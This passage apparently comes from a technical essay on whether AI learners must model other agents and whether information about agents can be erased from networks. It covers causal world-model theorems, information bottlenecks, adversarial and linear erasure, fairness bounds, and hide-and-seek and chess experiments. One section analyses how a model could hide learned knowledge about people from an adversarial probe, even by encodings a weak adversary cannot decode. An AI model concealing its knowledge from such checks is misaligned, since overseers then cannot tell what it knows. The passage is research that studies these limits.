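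They proved that if a learner chooses optimally after every such change, and after every random mixture of changes, its decisions are enough to reconstruct a causal model of the environment. This model includes the causal links and probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the learner's score. The result holds for almost all tasks that meet two conditions. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, and the learner's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its score. Forecasting the weather meets the second condition, but driving a car doesn't. If the learner falls slightly short of the optimum, the reconstruction has errors proportional to the shortfall and may omit weak causal links.

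A small calculation from Ceriscioli and Mohan, in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, shows how the reconstruction works. Their variables are abstract, but one of them could stand for a neighbour who takes the bus on 70% of rainy days and otherwise cycles. The learner earns a point for predicting correctly which she will do. An examiner who doesn't know her habits offers the learner a series of lotteries. With probability $q$ it rains and the neighbour travels as she usually would, and with probability $1-q$ someone makes her cycle. A prediction of "bus" is right with probability $0.7q$, and a prediction of "bicycle" with probability $1-0.7q$. An optimal learner switches from one answer to the other where these are equal, at

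$$q = \frac{1}{2\times 0.7} = \frac{5}{7}.$$

The examiner can calculate the 70% from the value of $q$ at which the learner switches, without watching the neighbour or looking inside the learner. In this case the recovered model of the environment is an agent model. If the variable instead described a valve that sticks in wet weather, the arithmetic would be the same and the learner would have a model of a valve.

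The theorem therefore requires a model of other agents only if they affect the learner's score. If a simulator scores turbine designs by their efficiency, no person's behaviour affects the score, and the required model covers only airflow and materials. If the score is revenue from selling the electricity, the model must also include the buyers. If an engineer rates the designs, the model must include the engineer's judgement, provided the learner has to keep scoring well when that judgement changes.

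Richens and Everitt state that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce such a model. If the training data don't contain enough information to determine the model, the learner can't acquire it and won't be robust. A developer who withholds information about agents accepts this loss of robustness, but only on tasks where agents matter.

### What a general learner must know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied learners that pursue many different goals in one environment through sequences of actions. They assumed that the environment has finitely many states, that the learner always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities governing what happens next stay fixed. Each goal consists of up to $n$ steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The learner's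 chance of achieving each goal must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

The learner's choices then determine an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and a learner with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.105 when $n$ is 51 and about 0.033 when $n$ is 501. Longer tasks therefore require a more accurate model, even from a learner that often fails.

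The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose that a robot's gripper picks up a bolt in 70% of attempts. An examiner asks the robot to make ten attempts and to commit beforehand to one of two goals, either at most $k$ successes or more than $k$. A robot that chooses well should choose more than $k$ when $k$ is 6 or less, and at most $k$ when $k$ is 7 or more. The examiner can roughly estimate the gripper's reliability from the value of $k$ at which the robot switches, and more attempts give a sharper estimate.

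Richens and colleagues also ran the method on learners that broke their assumptions. They trained these learners on random experience of an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every learner failed completely at some goals. The average error in the recovered model still fell as the learners became able to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would suggest. This supports the theorem, but only in a very simple environment with no other agents.

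The formula also allows a learner to be ignorant of rare events. With $n=501$ and $\delta=0.1$, it allows an error of about 0.002 in the estimated probability of an event that happens once in a thousand times, which is twice the actual probability. A learner could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. If other agents intervene only rarely in a learner's environment, the learner could be very capable without having learned that they ever do.

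Richens and colleagues proved that when goals have to be met at the very next step, even perfect performance implies no useful limit on the probabilities. In this setting, a learner that considers only immediate results can do without a world model. This is weak support for the myopic systems that Hubinger considered, because a system that predicts the next letter is also concerned only with the immediate result and still benefits from identifying the writer. Log loss rewards accurate probabilities, whereas the theorem concerns a learner that only has to pick the best action.

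A narrow goal doesn't let a learner avoid having information about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers a learner that maximises a single reward in an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions. There are $m^n$ ways to assign an action to each state, and each is the unique best policy in an equal share of all possible environments. Knowing which one is best therefore provides

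$$\log_2 m^n = n\log_2 m$$

bits about the environment, or 2,000 bits for 1,000 states and 4 actions. The figure is the same whether the environment is a mountain range or a market. In the market, some of the bits would concern how traders behave, because the right action in a given state may depend on that.

### When the environment contains other agents

The 2025 theorem makes no special provision for other agents, but if their habits stay fixed they become part of the environment's behaviour. Write $\pi(b \mid s)$ for the probability that another agent takes action $b$ in state $s$, and $T$ for the physical rules. The learner then faces the probabilities

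$$P(s'\mid s,a) = \sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

Suppose a delivery robot finds that a door opens 80% of the time when the robot waits. A caretaker may be opening the door, or the door may have an erratic motor. The robot can learn this rate without being able to distinguish the two cases. If the state also records where the caretaker is, the robot needs to predict her movements to plan well, and the recovered model will include them.

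Holeček and Lisý argue that this mixing is unavoidable when a learner can't see its opponent's moves. It learns how the world works against that particular opponent. They tested this in a version of rock-paper-scissors that doubles the reward whenever either player chooses paper. A model that received both players' moves learned the payoffs perfectly, but one that received only its own player's moves became worse than before training.

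Hiding other agents' actions from a learner may lead it to model those agents, because their habits become part of what it learns about how the environment works. A model that receives the actions as input can learn the rules without having to predict the actions. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it would only need to learn the outcomes of nine combinations of moves. This model would stay free of opponents' habits, though the part of the system that chooses moves could still learn them.

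Other agents also learn, which breaks the assumption of fixed probabilities. *MetaMind* (2026) argues that reliable prediction among adaptive agents requires inferring their goals and beliefs, and *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a similar argument that simple predictors treat a partner's changing behaviour as noise. Both arguments motivate systems with built-in models of other agents, but neither proves that a learner must have such a model.

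The 2024 theorem has a related problem. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) distinguishes between agents who choose their strategies before they learn of a change in the environment and agents who choose afterwards. If the bus company doubles its fares, the neighbour may decide to cycle if she hears about it in time, but otherwise she will probably go to the bus stop as usual. A learner that has to predict her correctly in both cases needs some information about what she wants and what she has heard, beyond the fact that she takes the bus on 70% of rainy days. Requiring robustness around agents who adapt may therefore reward a richer agent model than the theorem describes.

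Later work has removed some of the theorems' other restrictions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the 2024 result to tasks in which the learner's actions affect its environment, such as controlling a robot in a factory. It also gives conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model and work out the best policies for the other agents present. The workshop version assumes that the examiner knows all the variables and the exact utility function in advance. Even when these conditions hold, a person may not follow their best policy, so the result does not amount to a psychological model.

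Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the 2025 theorem to learners that act partly at random and can't see everything in their environment. The extended theorem assumes a learner that is good at goals about the true state of the environment, including parts it can't see, such as other people's beliefs. To be good at "make Noor believe that the pitcher contains oat milk", for example, a learner would need information about how her beliefs change. The theorem doesn't show that every general learner must model minds, because, as Cifuentes points out, its conclusion can fail if the goals refer only to what the learner observes. If every state looked the same, a learner could achieve all such goals perfectly with no information about the underlying world. Cifuentes left open how much a learner must know in less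 extreme cases. He also warned that the result might not hold if learners had to reach their goals quickly, because his proof relies on a learner that can wander at random for an unlimited time.

### Whether capability is enough

Both theorems concern only the environment in which the learner performs well, so neither implies that a capable learner will model agents in every environment. If the environment contains no agents, the recovered model won't contain any either. The robustness in the 2024 theorem also doesn't extend to the arrival of new agents. Richens and Everitt considered changes to the variables already in the environment, and they list the addition of new variables among the changes that their framework doesn't naturally represent. A learner could therefore be perfectly robust to the changes they considered and still fail when an agent is added to its environment.

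The same limit applies to learners of any capability. Let $Z$ be some fact about agents that could have been otherwise, such as whether reviewers prefer short reports. Let $D$ be everything that the learner receives during training, including its rewards, and let $\theta$ be the finished network. Apart from $D$, the network depends only on its starting design and on random numbers. If neither of these carries information about $Z$, then

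$$I(Z;\theta) \le I(Z;D).$$

If the training material would have been just as likely whatever the reviewers preferred, the learner can't infer their preferences from it. A more capable learner may extract more of the information in $D$, but no more than $D$ contains. Because of the leaks that Christiano described, though, a developer could rarely show that the right-hand side is exactly zero.

This limit doesn't cover general reasoning about agency, because mathematical facts are the same in every possible world. A learner that has never met an opponent can still derive the uniform strategy for rock-paper-scissors from the payoffs. A sufficiently good theorem prover might work out much of game theory, including how an ideally rational agent would respond to threats. Its proofs would not establish whether any such agents exist or what they want. Garrabrant's concern about convergence is therefore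 more plausible for abstract reasoning about agents than for knowledge of people. Even then, something in training has to make the derivation useful, because a learner won't necessarily work out everything it can.

Richens and colleagues suggest that single-agent tasks might be enough to produce many of the abilities people associate with human intelligence. The goals in their proof are simple choices about where to go in an environment with no other agents, yet a learner needs an accurate world model to achieve them reliably. They argue that this could explain abilities such as planning and social cognition without appealing to social pressures. If they are right, Ngo was too pessimistic about training a general intelligence without other agents. But a world model supports social cognition only if it represents other agents, so a learner trained without them would still need to get information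 about them from another source.

Deployment can provide that information, since a learner that finishes training with no information about people may then spend months reading their instructions and seeing which of its suggestions they accept. If it can adjust its behaviour to what it observes, people's habits become worth learning as soon as those habits affect its success. It would start at a disadvantage to the predictor in the example of the two writers, which already knew both writers' habits and only had to decide between them. A learner from an empty world would also have to discover that writers exist.

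## Theory: what removing information can guarantee, and the least it must cost

A developer who can't keep other agents out of the training material can still try to stop the network from carrying information about them. Suppose a delivery robot has to predict whether a door will open. Let $X$ be its camera image, $Y$ what the door does, and $Z$ whether another agent is present. The first layers of the robot's network turn the image into a representation $R$, a list of numbers that the later layers use to compute the prediction. An information bottleneck and adversarial removal both change the training objective to limit the information in $R$, but only adversarial removal includes $Z$ in that objective.

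### The information bottleneck

A recording of speech contains far more information than a transcript of the words, and whether the rest is relevant depends on its use. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, made this precise by choosing the representation that minimises

$$I(R;X) - \beta\, I(R;Y).$$

The first term measures how many bits $R$ carries about the input, and the second measures how many it carries about the target. $\beta$ sets the weight on the second term. When $\beta$ is zero, the best representation maps every input to the same point, and as $\beta$ grows the representation keeps more detail. Mutual information is generally hard to compute, so *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) trained neural networks on a bound that is easier to calculate.

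A perfectly optimised bottleneck is guaranteed to discard information about agents who make no difference to the target. In the solution that Tishby and colleagues derived, the way an input is represented depends only on the probabilities it implies for the target. If two images imply the same chance that the door will open, the network represents them in the same way, even if one shows a person and the other an empty corridor.

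It may well keep information about agents who affect what the robot has to predict. Suppose the robot has to predict whether the door will open and whether its own wheels will slip. Someone is near the door half of the time, and the door opens with probability 0.8 when someone is there and 0.2 when nobody is. The floor is wet half of the time, regardless of whether anyone is there, and the wheels slip with probability 0.6 on a wet floor and 0.4 on a dry one. Each fact takes 1 bit to encode, but the presence of a person provides about 0.28 bits of information about the target, and the state of the floor only about 0.03.

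If the network has to carry each fact whole or drop it, the fact about the person is worth carrying once $\beta$ exceeds about 3.6, and the fact about the floor once $\beta$ exceeds about 34. A developer who tightens the bottleneck by lowering $\beta$ will therefore remove the fact about the floor first. Between the two values, the network carries information about the person and none about the floor.

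A bottleneck discards the information that improves prediction of the target least per bit. This might include a detailed account of what a person believes, if that took many bits and barely improved the prediction. A much tighter bottleneck would probably still keep the fact that a person is present.

### Training against an adversary

The alternative is to name the information that has to go. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) states the aim as keeping as much of the input as possible while limiting what the representation reveals about $Z$:

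$$\max\, I(R;X) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(R;Z) \le \epsilon.$$

Erasure is perfect when $I(R;Z)=0$. A perfectly erased representation can keep at most $H(X\mid Z)$ bits of information about the input, which is the uncertainty about the input that remains once $Z$ is known. If an image consisted of ten independent random bits, one of which, $Z$, recorded whether someone was present, perfect erasure could keep at most 9 bits. A representation that kept 9.5 bits would leak at least half a bit about $Z$. For some data, no representation can reach these limits. A network can also erase perfectly but uselessly by outputting random numbers.

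Since nobody can easily measure $I(R;Z)$ in a large network, developers train a second network, the adversary, to predict $Z$ from $R$. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, used this method for a different purpose. They wanted classifiers trained on one kind of data, such as computer-generated images, to work on another, such as photographs, so they trained the network to hide which kind an image belonged to. With the presence of an agent in place of the kind of image, their objective is

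$$E(\theta_f,\theta_y,\theta_a) = L_y(\theta_f,\theta_y) - \lambda L_a(\theta_f,\theta_a).$$

Here $\theta_f$ are the weights of the layers that produce $R$ (the feature extractor), $\theta_y$ those of the layers that predict the door, and $\theta_a$ those of the adversary. $L_y$ is the loss on the door and $L_a$ is the adversary's loss on $Z$. Training adjusts $\theta_f$ and $\theta_y$ to minimize $E$. It adjusts $\theta_a$ to maximize $E$, which means making the adversary as accurate as possible.

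Ordinary training software moves all the weights in the direction that lowers a loss, so it needs a small change to handle two opposed aims. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) supplied one, the gradient reversal layer, which sits between the feature extractor and the adversary. When an image passes forward through the network, this layer does nothing, and the adversary receives $R$ unchanged. The software then works backwards from the two losses, calculating how each weight affected them. The adversary's own weights change in the usual way, so it gets better at detecting the agent. When the calculation passes back through the reversal layer, the layer multiplies it by $-\lambda$. The feature extractor therefore changes in the direction that makes the adversary worse, while the loss on the door pushes it to stay useful. With step size $\mu$, its update is

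$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\frac{\partial L_a}{\partial \theta_f}\right).$$

Suppose that raising one of the extractor's weights improves both predictions, with a gradient of −0.3 for the door and −0.5 for the adversary. If $\lambda$ is 1, the bracket is 0.2, and training lowers the weight even though this makes the prediction of the door worse. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the bracket is −0.05, and training raises the weight.

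The guarantee is easiest to see with a perfect adversary. Under log loss, no adversary can do better than $H(Z\mid R)$, the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains given $R$. If both predictors reach their optimum, the feature extractor is in effect minimising

$$H(Y\mid R) + \lambda\, I(R;Z).$$

With a large enough $\lambda$, the best solution has $I(R;Z)=0$, so no predictor could tell from $R$ whether an agent was present. Keeping the information about the person lowers the uncertainty about the door by 0.28 bits but adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times 1 bit, so the network does better by keeping all of it than none of it whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.28.

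A real adversary can express only some predictors, and the guarantee covers only those. Ganin and colleagues estimate the distance between two groups of representations as $2(1-2\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate of a classifier trained to separate them. If the classifier is wrong half of the time, the estimated distance is zero, but as with a failed probe, this may mean only that the classifier is too simple. They note that the theory behind their method requires the adversary to be able to express every predictor that the later layers can. A developer who made the rest of the learner more capable would therefore have to make the adversary more capable too.

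### What linear erasure guarantees

Developers can also edit a network's representation after training. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) derives the smallest edit that stops every linear predictor from recovering an attribute. A linear predictor can only weight and add the numbers in the representation. After the edit, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best predictor that always gives the same answer. This holds for every convex loss, including log loss.

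Belrose and colleagues proved that a representation has this property exactly when its average is the same for every value of the attribute. A linear predictor's average output for a group depends only on the group's average representation, and variation around that average can't lower a convex loss. If the averages coincide, the predictor has nothing to work with. The edit is

$$R' = R - W^{+}PW\,(R-\mathbb{E}[R]).$$

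The matrix $W$ transforms the numbers so that they have equal variance and are uncorrelated, $P$ picks out the directions correlated with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ undoes the transformation. For an attribute with two values, such as present or absent, the edit removes at most one direction.

A nonlinear predictor may still recover all of the information. In the earlier example where a linear probe failed, two units together determine a random bit $b$. The average of each unit is the same whether $b$ is 0 or 1, so the linear guarantee already holds and the edit would not change either unit.

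The later layers of a neural network are nonlinear, so they could recover such a bit. Belrose and colleagues proposed an eraser for every layer, fitted in order from first to last because an edit at one layer changes the next layer's input. They suggested that developers might eventually build this into training, but left open whether a network would then encode the attribute completely nonlinearly. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) warns that a concept may still be recoverable from the output of a model that only turns linear scores into probabilities, because that conversion is nonlinear and a second classifier that receives the probabilities can sometimes use this.

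The linear guarantee has other gaps, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses for medical images. The guarantee holds exactly only on the data that the developer used to fit the eraser. Fitting the eraser also requires a label for the attribute on every example, so somebody has to decide beforehand which facts about agents matter and record them.

He and colleagues also proved that linear erasure conflicts with a natural stricter requirement. A developer might want the representation to reveal nothing linear about the person even to someone who knows what the door did. Take any linear score computed from $R'$, and suppose that it averages $m_1$ when the door opens and $m_0$ when it stays shut, whether or not a person is there. Its overall average is then $0.8m_1+0.2m_0$ with a person and $0.2m_1+0.8m_0$ without one. The difference is

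$$0.6\,(m_1-m_0),$$

and ordinary linear erasure requires this to be zero. So $m_1$ must equal $m_0$, and the score no longer separates an opening door from a shut one on average. An erased representation that keeps a linear signal about the door must therefore still carry a linear signal about the person, for anything that also has the outcome. The robot has the outcome a moment later.

### The least that removal can cost

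Perfect removal has a price that no method can avoid if the target depends on the attribute. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, studied decisions that are supposed to be independent of something like gender. Let $\mathrm{Err}_1$ be the error rate of a yes-or-no prediction when $Z=1$, and $\mathrm{Err}_0$ its error rate when $Z=0$. If the prediction is independent of $Z$, then

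$$\mathrm{Err}_0+\mathrm{Err}_1 \ \ge\ \bigl|P(Y=1\mid Z=0)-P(Y=1\mid Z=1)\bigr|.$$

For the door, the right-hand side is $0.8-0.2=0.6$. To prove the bound here, we use the fact that the robot's prediction is independent of whether an agent is present, so it predicts "opens" with the same frequency $q$ in both cases. When an agent is present, the door opens 80% of the time, so the robot must be wrong at least $|0.8-q|$ of the time. When no agent is present, it must be wrong at least $|q-0.2|$ of the time. These sum to at least 0.6 for any $q$, so the robot errs at least 30% of the time in at least one of the two cases.

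Two extreme situations show most clearly how much more a restricted robot errs than an unrestricted one. In the first, the presence of an agent is the only useful evidence. A robot that uses it predicts "opens" when somebody is there and "stays shut" otherwise. It errs 20% of the time in each case, so its two error rates sum to 0.4. Without this evidence, the two rates sum to exactly 1, however often the robot predicts "opens".

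In the second situation the camera also shows a latch that determines what the door will do. The unrestricted robot now makes no errors, while the restricted one still can't get the sum below 0.6. It has to get some predictions wrong that it could have got right, because correct predictions would be evidence of when somebody was there. Perfect removal has to blur information about the latch, even though the latch is purely physical, because its state is correlated with the agent's presence.

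This bound holds for every possible algorithm, so making a system more capable cannot lower it. A more capable rival without the restriction can keep improving towards zero error, so the gap between the restricted and unrestricted systems may grow.

The loss can have little effect on average performance. Suppose that an agent is present only 1% of the time, and that the robot has no other evidence. If the robot always predicts "stays shut", its overall error rate is 20.6%, compared with 20% for a robot that takes the agent into account. But when an agent is present, it is wrong four times out of five. Zhao and Gordon make the same point about minority groups, for whom the error rate can be large even when the overall rate is small.

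Incomplete removal lowers the bound by the amount of dependence that remains. If the robot predicts "opens" 10 percentage points more often when an agent is present, the two error rates must sum to at least 0.5. Practical methods may produce more error than the bound requires. Zhao and Gordon used adversarial training to remove gender information from a network that predicted income from census records. The strongest setting raised the sum of the two error rates from 0.275 to 0.360, while the bound was only about 0.17.

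If the target is equally common with and without agents, the bound is zero. A turbine design's efficiency doesn't depend on who is in the building, so this argument gives no reason to expect a loss from hiding who is there. As with the theorems about robust learners, the loss occurs on tasks in which agents affect the outcome.

### Facts about people that never vary

In all of these cases the hidden fact changes from one example to the next. Christiano pointed out that this isn't true of the knowledge that worried him most, knowledge of what people are like. He considered a game in which a model computes intermediate states, an adversary tries to extract certain facts from them, and training adjusts the model until the adversary fails. The game tests whether the states contain those facts only if the adversary doesn't already know them.

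This condition is easy to meet when the fact is whether a person is at a door. The person is there in some images and not in others, so an adversary that consistently does better than the base rate must be getting the information from the representation. But the fact that people look for an object where they last saw it is equally true in every example. An adversary trained to answer questions about people would store this fact in its own weights. It would keep answering correctly even if the developer replaced the representation with zeros, so its success would not be evidence about the model.

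Mutual information has the same problem. If $Z$ is a constant, then $H(Z)=0$, and so

$$I(R;Z)\le H(Z)=0$$

for every network, including one full of accurate human psychology. To get a meaningful number, a developer would have to repeat the entire training process in many worlds where human nature differed, and then test whether the finished networks differed accordingly. There is only one such world to train in. A bottleneck doesn't help either, because it counts what the representation carries about the current input, while general knowledge of people can sit in the weights.

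A developer could limit the adversary's training time or computing power so that it can't learn the facts by itself, then compare it with a copy that doesn't receive the representation. If the adversary with the representation learned to answer questions about people faster, the representation must have helped. But the model may learn about people and easily disguise what it has learned from such a weak adversary.

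If information about people improves performance on the task, training would favour hiding it from the adversary over deleting it. A model that hides the information may leave the adversary with the same loss $L_a$ as a model that deletes it, but the model that hides it has a lower task loss $L_y$. Its value of $E$, which training minimises, is therefore lower. The objective rewards deletion only when the adversary can recover the information from every encoding that the model could find and use.

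It is unclear how strong an adversary would have to be. Belrose and colleagues note that in the worst case a representation could encode an attribute cryptographically, so that no feasible computation could decode it without the key. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such an encoding, but much simpler encodings would defeat a weak adversary. Christiano was mostly put off by his other objections to hiding information about people, but he remained interested in whether some version of the game could work.

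### What a simulation can vary

In a simulated world, a developer can vary some facts that are fixed in the real one. The simulator can toss one coin to decide whether another agent is present, and a second to decide whether that agent opens doors for robots or ignores them. The developer then has a correct label for every example, and the adversary can't predict the results unless the representation reveals them. The first half of Christiano's difficulty therefore doesn't apply to the presence and type of an agent. The second half still does, since a model could hide the results from an adversary that was too weak.

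A simulator may even make the adversary unnecessary. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no one can feasibly hide an attribute from every nonlinear adversary without damaging the rest of the representation, unless they know in detail how the data are generated. If a known program generates the data, they suggest, a developer may be able to cut the causal links between the attribute and everything the learner receives. In the door example, the program could leave the caretaker out of the image and open the door at random. The learner's input would then contain no information about the caretaker, so the learner would have nothing to hide from an adversary. But agents would have no visible effect in this training world, so the learner would get no practice at tasks where they do.

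Randomising the types of agents also fails to vary what all the types have in common. Some simulated caretakers might like robots and others might not, but all of them would move towards what they want and act on what they have seen. These regularities would be constant across examples, as human nature is in real data. A developer could try to vary them too, for example by including agents whose beliefs don't depend on what they see, but each such change covers only one more regularity that somebody thought of. The approach is therefore better suited to removing information about specific facts, such as who is present and what they prefer, than about agency in general.

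Successfully removing information about an agent's presence from a representation doesn't necessarily remove it from the whole network either. A feature extractor that has to produce the same representation with and without a person may do so by learning what people look like and cancelling their effect. The later layers would then receive no information about whether a person is present, but the earlier layers would contain a detector for people that someone could reuse.

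### Inferring agents again from new observations

Even if removal works perfectly and each representation is independent of whether an agent is present, a system with memory can still detect the agent by combining several representations. For example, a door might be open half of the time whether or not a caretaker is in the room. When the room is empty, draughts open or shut the door at random every minute. When the caretaker is there, the door stays as it was in 90% of minutes.

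A single image of this door contains no information about the caretaker, so a perfect adversary working on single images would find nothing to remove. Two successive images contain a little. If the door stays the same ten times in a row, and the two possibilities were equally likely to begin with, the odds in favour of the caretaker are

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^{10}\approx 357$$

to 1. To prevent this, the developer would have to apply the adversary to everything the system remembers, and the adversary would have to find patterns over time as well as the system can.

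Even if a developer erased a stored fact about a person, a system that kept learning during deployment could work it out again by watching that person. The eraser may also fail on new observations that differ from the data used to fit it. For example, an eraser fitted to caretakers who walk through doors may have no effect on the signals left by someone who operates the door from another floor.

A developer could keep the restriction in force during deployment by filtering every new observation and everything the system computes from its memory. The unavoidable loss of performance would then last as long as the system ran. A robot restricted in this way could not give way to a person in a doorway, because its actions could not depend on whether anyone was there.

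## Experiments: whether agent modelling needs other agents in the training world

The theorems describe what a capable learner must know about agents that affect its score, but not what ordinary training produces or how quickly a learner that has never encountered another agent would come to understand its first one. Experiments with games and with stories about beliefs partly answer these questions. In each experiment, it matters whether the learner has a model of another agent or only of the game.

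### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a study, carried out mostly at OpenAI, that trained simulated players at hide-and-seek. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The hiders earn a point while all of them are out of sight and lose a point while a seeker can see any of them. The seekers earn the reverse. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers can't move and nobody scores. Players can grab objects and lock them in place, but they earn nothing for doing so. They train by playing against copies of themselves, which is called self-play.

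At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them. By about 100 million games, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and within another 10 million the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building. Baker and colleagues expected the progression to end at this point. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter, which the simulated physics happened to allow. The hiders then learned to lock every box first.

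Locking the ramps before the seekers can move doesn't require a model of the seekers, though it looks like foresight. At that stage the hiders kept meeting seekers that used ramps, so locking them first was a good habit, much as always playing paper is against opponents who favour rock. Reward alone could have produced that habit. Baker and colleagues measured how far the objects moved and how many the players locked, which doesn't show whether the hiders were predicting the seekers' moves or acting from habit. One way to test this would be to pair trained hiders with seekers that never touch ramps, and to let the hiders keep their memory between games. Hiders that modelled their opponents should eventually stop locking the ramps.

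The players probably did make some predictions while running and chasing, at least about where a visible player was heading. This is the crudest kind of agent model, and it required little inference because each player received the positions and velocities of the others in view.

Baker and colleagues also tested whether the players' experience helped them with five new tasks that had no opponents. In one, six boxes slide behind a wall to the left or right, and the learner has to report how many went each way. In another, it has to find a box in one of six rooms, lock it and return to its starting point. They compared the hide-and-seek players with networks that started from scratch and networks that had trained on a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Hide-and-seek training gave slightly better results on three of the five tasks. The networks rewarded for novelty did slightly better at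 counting boxes, and those starting from scratch learned to build a shelter a little faster.

The study gives mixed support to Ngo's argument that other agents make training effective. Competition produced a series of increasingly hard tasks that nobody had to design, whereas the reward for novelty led to a lot of box-pushing only when the designers restricted it to the positions of the boxes. But little of what the players learned in competition helped them elsewhere. None of the five test tasks required them to predict another player, so the study doesn't show whether having opponents taught them anything about agents in general.

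### Chess players and chess positions

Chess allows a more exact test, because researchers know the board position and can calculate the best moves. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The models received each game as a string of moves and learned only to predict the next character. They had to work out the rules, and even the existence of a board, from these strings.

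A linear probe on the larger model identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, so the model had learned to model the game. Karvonen then trained a probe on mid-game activations to tell chess players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050, and it was right 90.5% of the time. The same kind of probe on a network with random weights reached 69.3%, so some of the difference in skill can be detected from the moves without training the network. The remaining 21 percentage points came from what the model had learned.

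To check that the model used this information, Karvonen found a direction in its activations that separated games by strong players from games by weak ones. He then pushed the activations in that direction while the model played the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting. From the normal starting position, this raised the model's win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, but a push in the opposite direction cut it to 11.9%. The push towards skill helped more when games started from positions produced by 20 random moves, raising the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the model had been continuing these games as weak players would, because random moves look like the work of weak players.

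This is a limited model of another agent. As in the example of the two writers, the model estimates something about whoever is producing the text, here a player's skill, and uses the estimate to predict that player's moves. Nothing in the evidence suggests that it represents what a player believes or intends. The model learned about skill from the moves alone, so a developer couldn't have kept that information out by removing the players' ratings from the data.

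Karvonen was extending an earlier experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a similar model on Othello games made up of random legal moves. That model also learned to represent the board, but its data contained no players trying to win, and therefore no skill to estimate. A network can evidently learn the rules of a competitive game from data that no goal-directed player produced, though this one learned to make legal moves, not to play well.

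The chess engine Leela Chess Zero plays well and learned from games against itself, so its training contained opponents but no people. The full engine uses a separate program to search through possible continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, left out this program and asked whether the network that proposes moves had learned to look ahead by itself. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version of it did not. Each puzzle has a single winning line, made up of the player's move, the opponent's reply, the player's next move and sometimes more.

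A probe trained on the network's activations in the starting position could predict the destination square of the player's second move (the third move in the line, counting the opponent's reply) with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. Jenner and colleagues then changed one piece on the board so that the winning move no longer worked, and copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. Copying the activations for the third move's destination square had an unusually large effect. In one of the later layers, it lowered the probability of the right first move from 50% to about 13% on average. So the network represents its own future move and uses it to choose the present one.

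The opponent's reply didn't have a similar effect. Jenner and colleagues were unsure why, but thought the reply might be obvious in most of these puzzles, since the opponent often just captures a piece that the player has sacrificed. Another possibility is that making the network overlook the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the same network and found traces of the player's own moves up to the seventh in the line, as well as evidence that the network considers alternative lines. Probes could recover information about the opponent's replies, but when a reply went to a square that no other move in the line went to, changing the activations there had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle. It remains unclear whether the network uses this information indirectly.

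Even if the network does use it, this need not be a model of any particular opponent. A player who looks three moves ahead chooses the first move $m_1$ that achieves

$$\max_{m_1}\,\min_{m_2}\,\max_{m_3}\; v(m_1,m_2,m_3),$$

where $v$ is the value of the resulting position to the player. The reply $m_2$ is the one that hurts the player most, and it follows from the rules of chess. It would be the same whether the opponent was a cautious grandmaster or another copy of the network. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied also received only the current position, so it had no earlier moves from which to infer an opponent's habits.

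The evidence from Leela therefore mainly points to a model of the game. That model still counts as an agent model in the loose sense, because anyone who can calculate the best reply can predict opponents who usually find it. One could look for a more specific agent model by training a network against opponents that share a characteristic mistake. If the network then represented the mistaken reply instead of the best one, it would have learned about those opponents and not only about chess.

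A later study of Leela shows that a learner can work out an exchange of moves correctly and then act as if it hadn't, so a test for agent models that looked only at its play would miss the calculation. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped at each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, a middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead worked normally in these positions, but the later layers overrode it in favour of quieter, safer moves. When the researchers pushed the activations away from safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

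### Rewarding correct answers about beliefs

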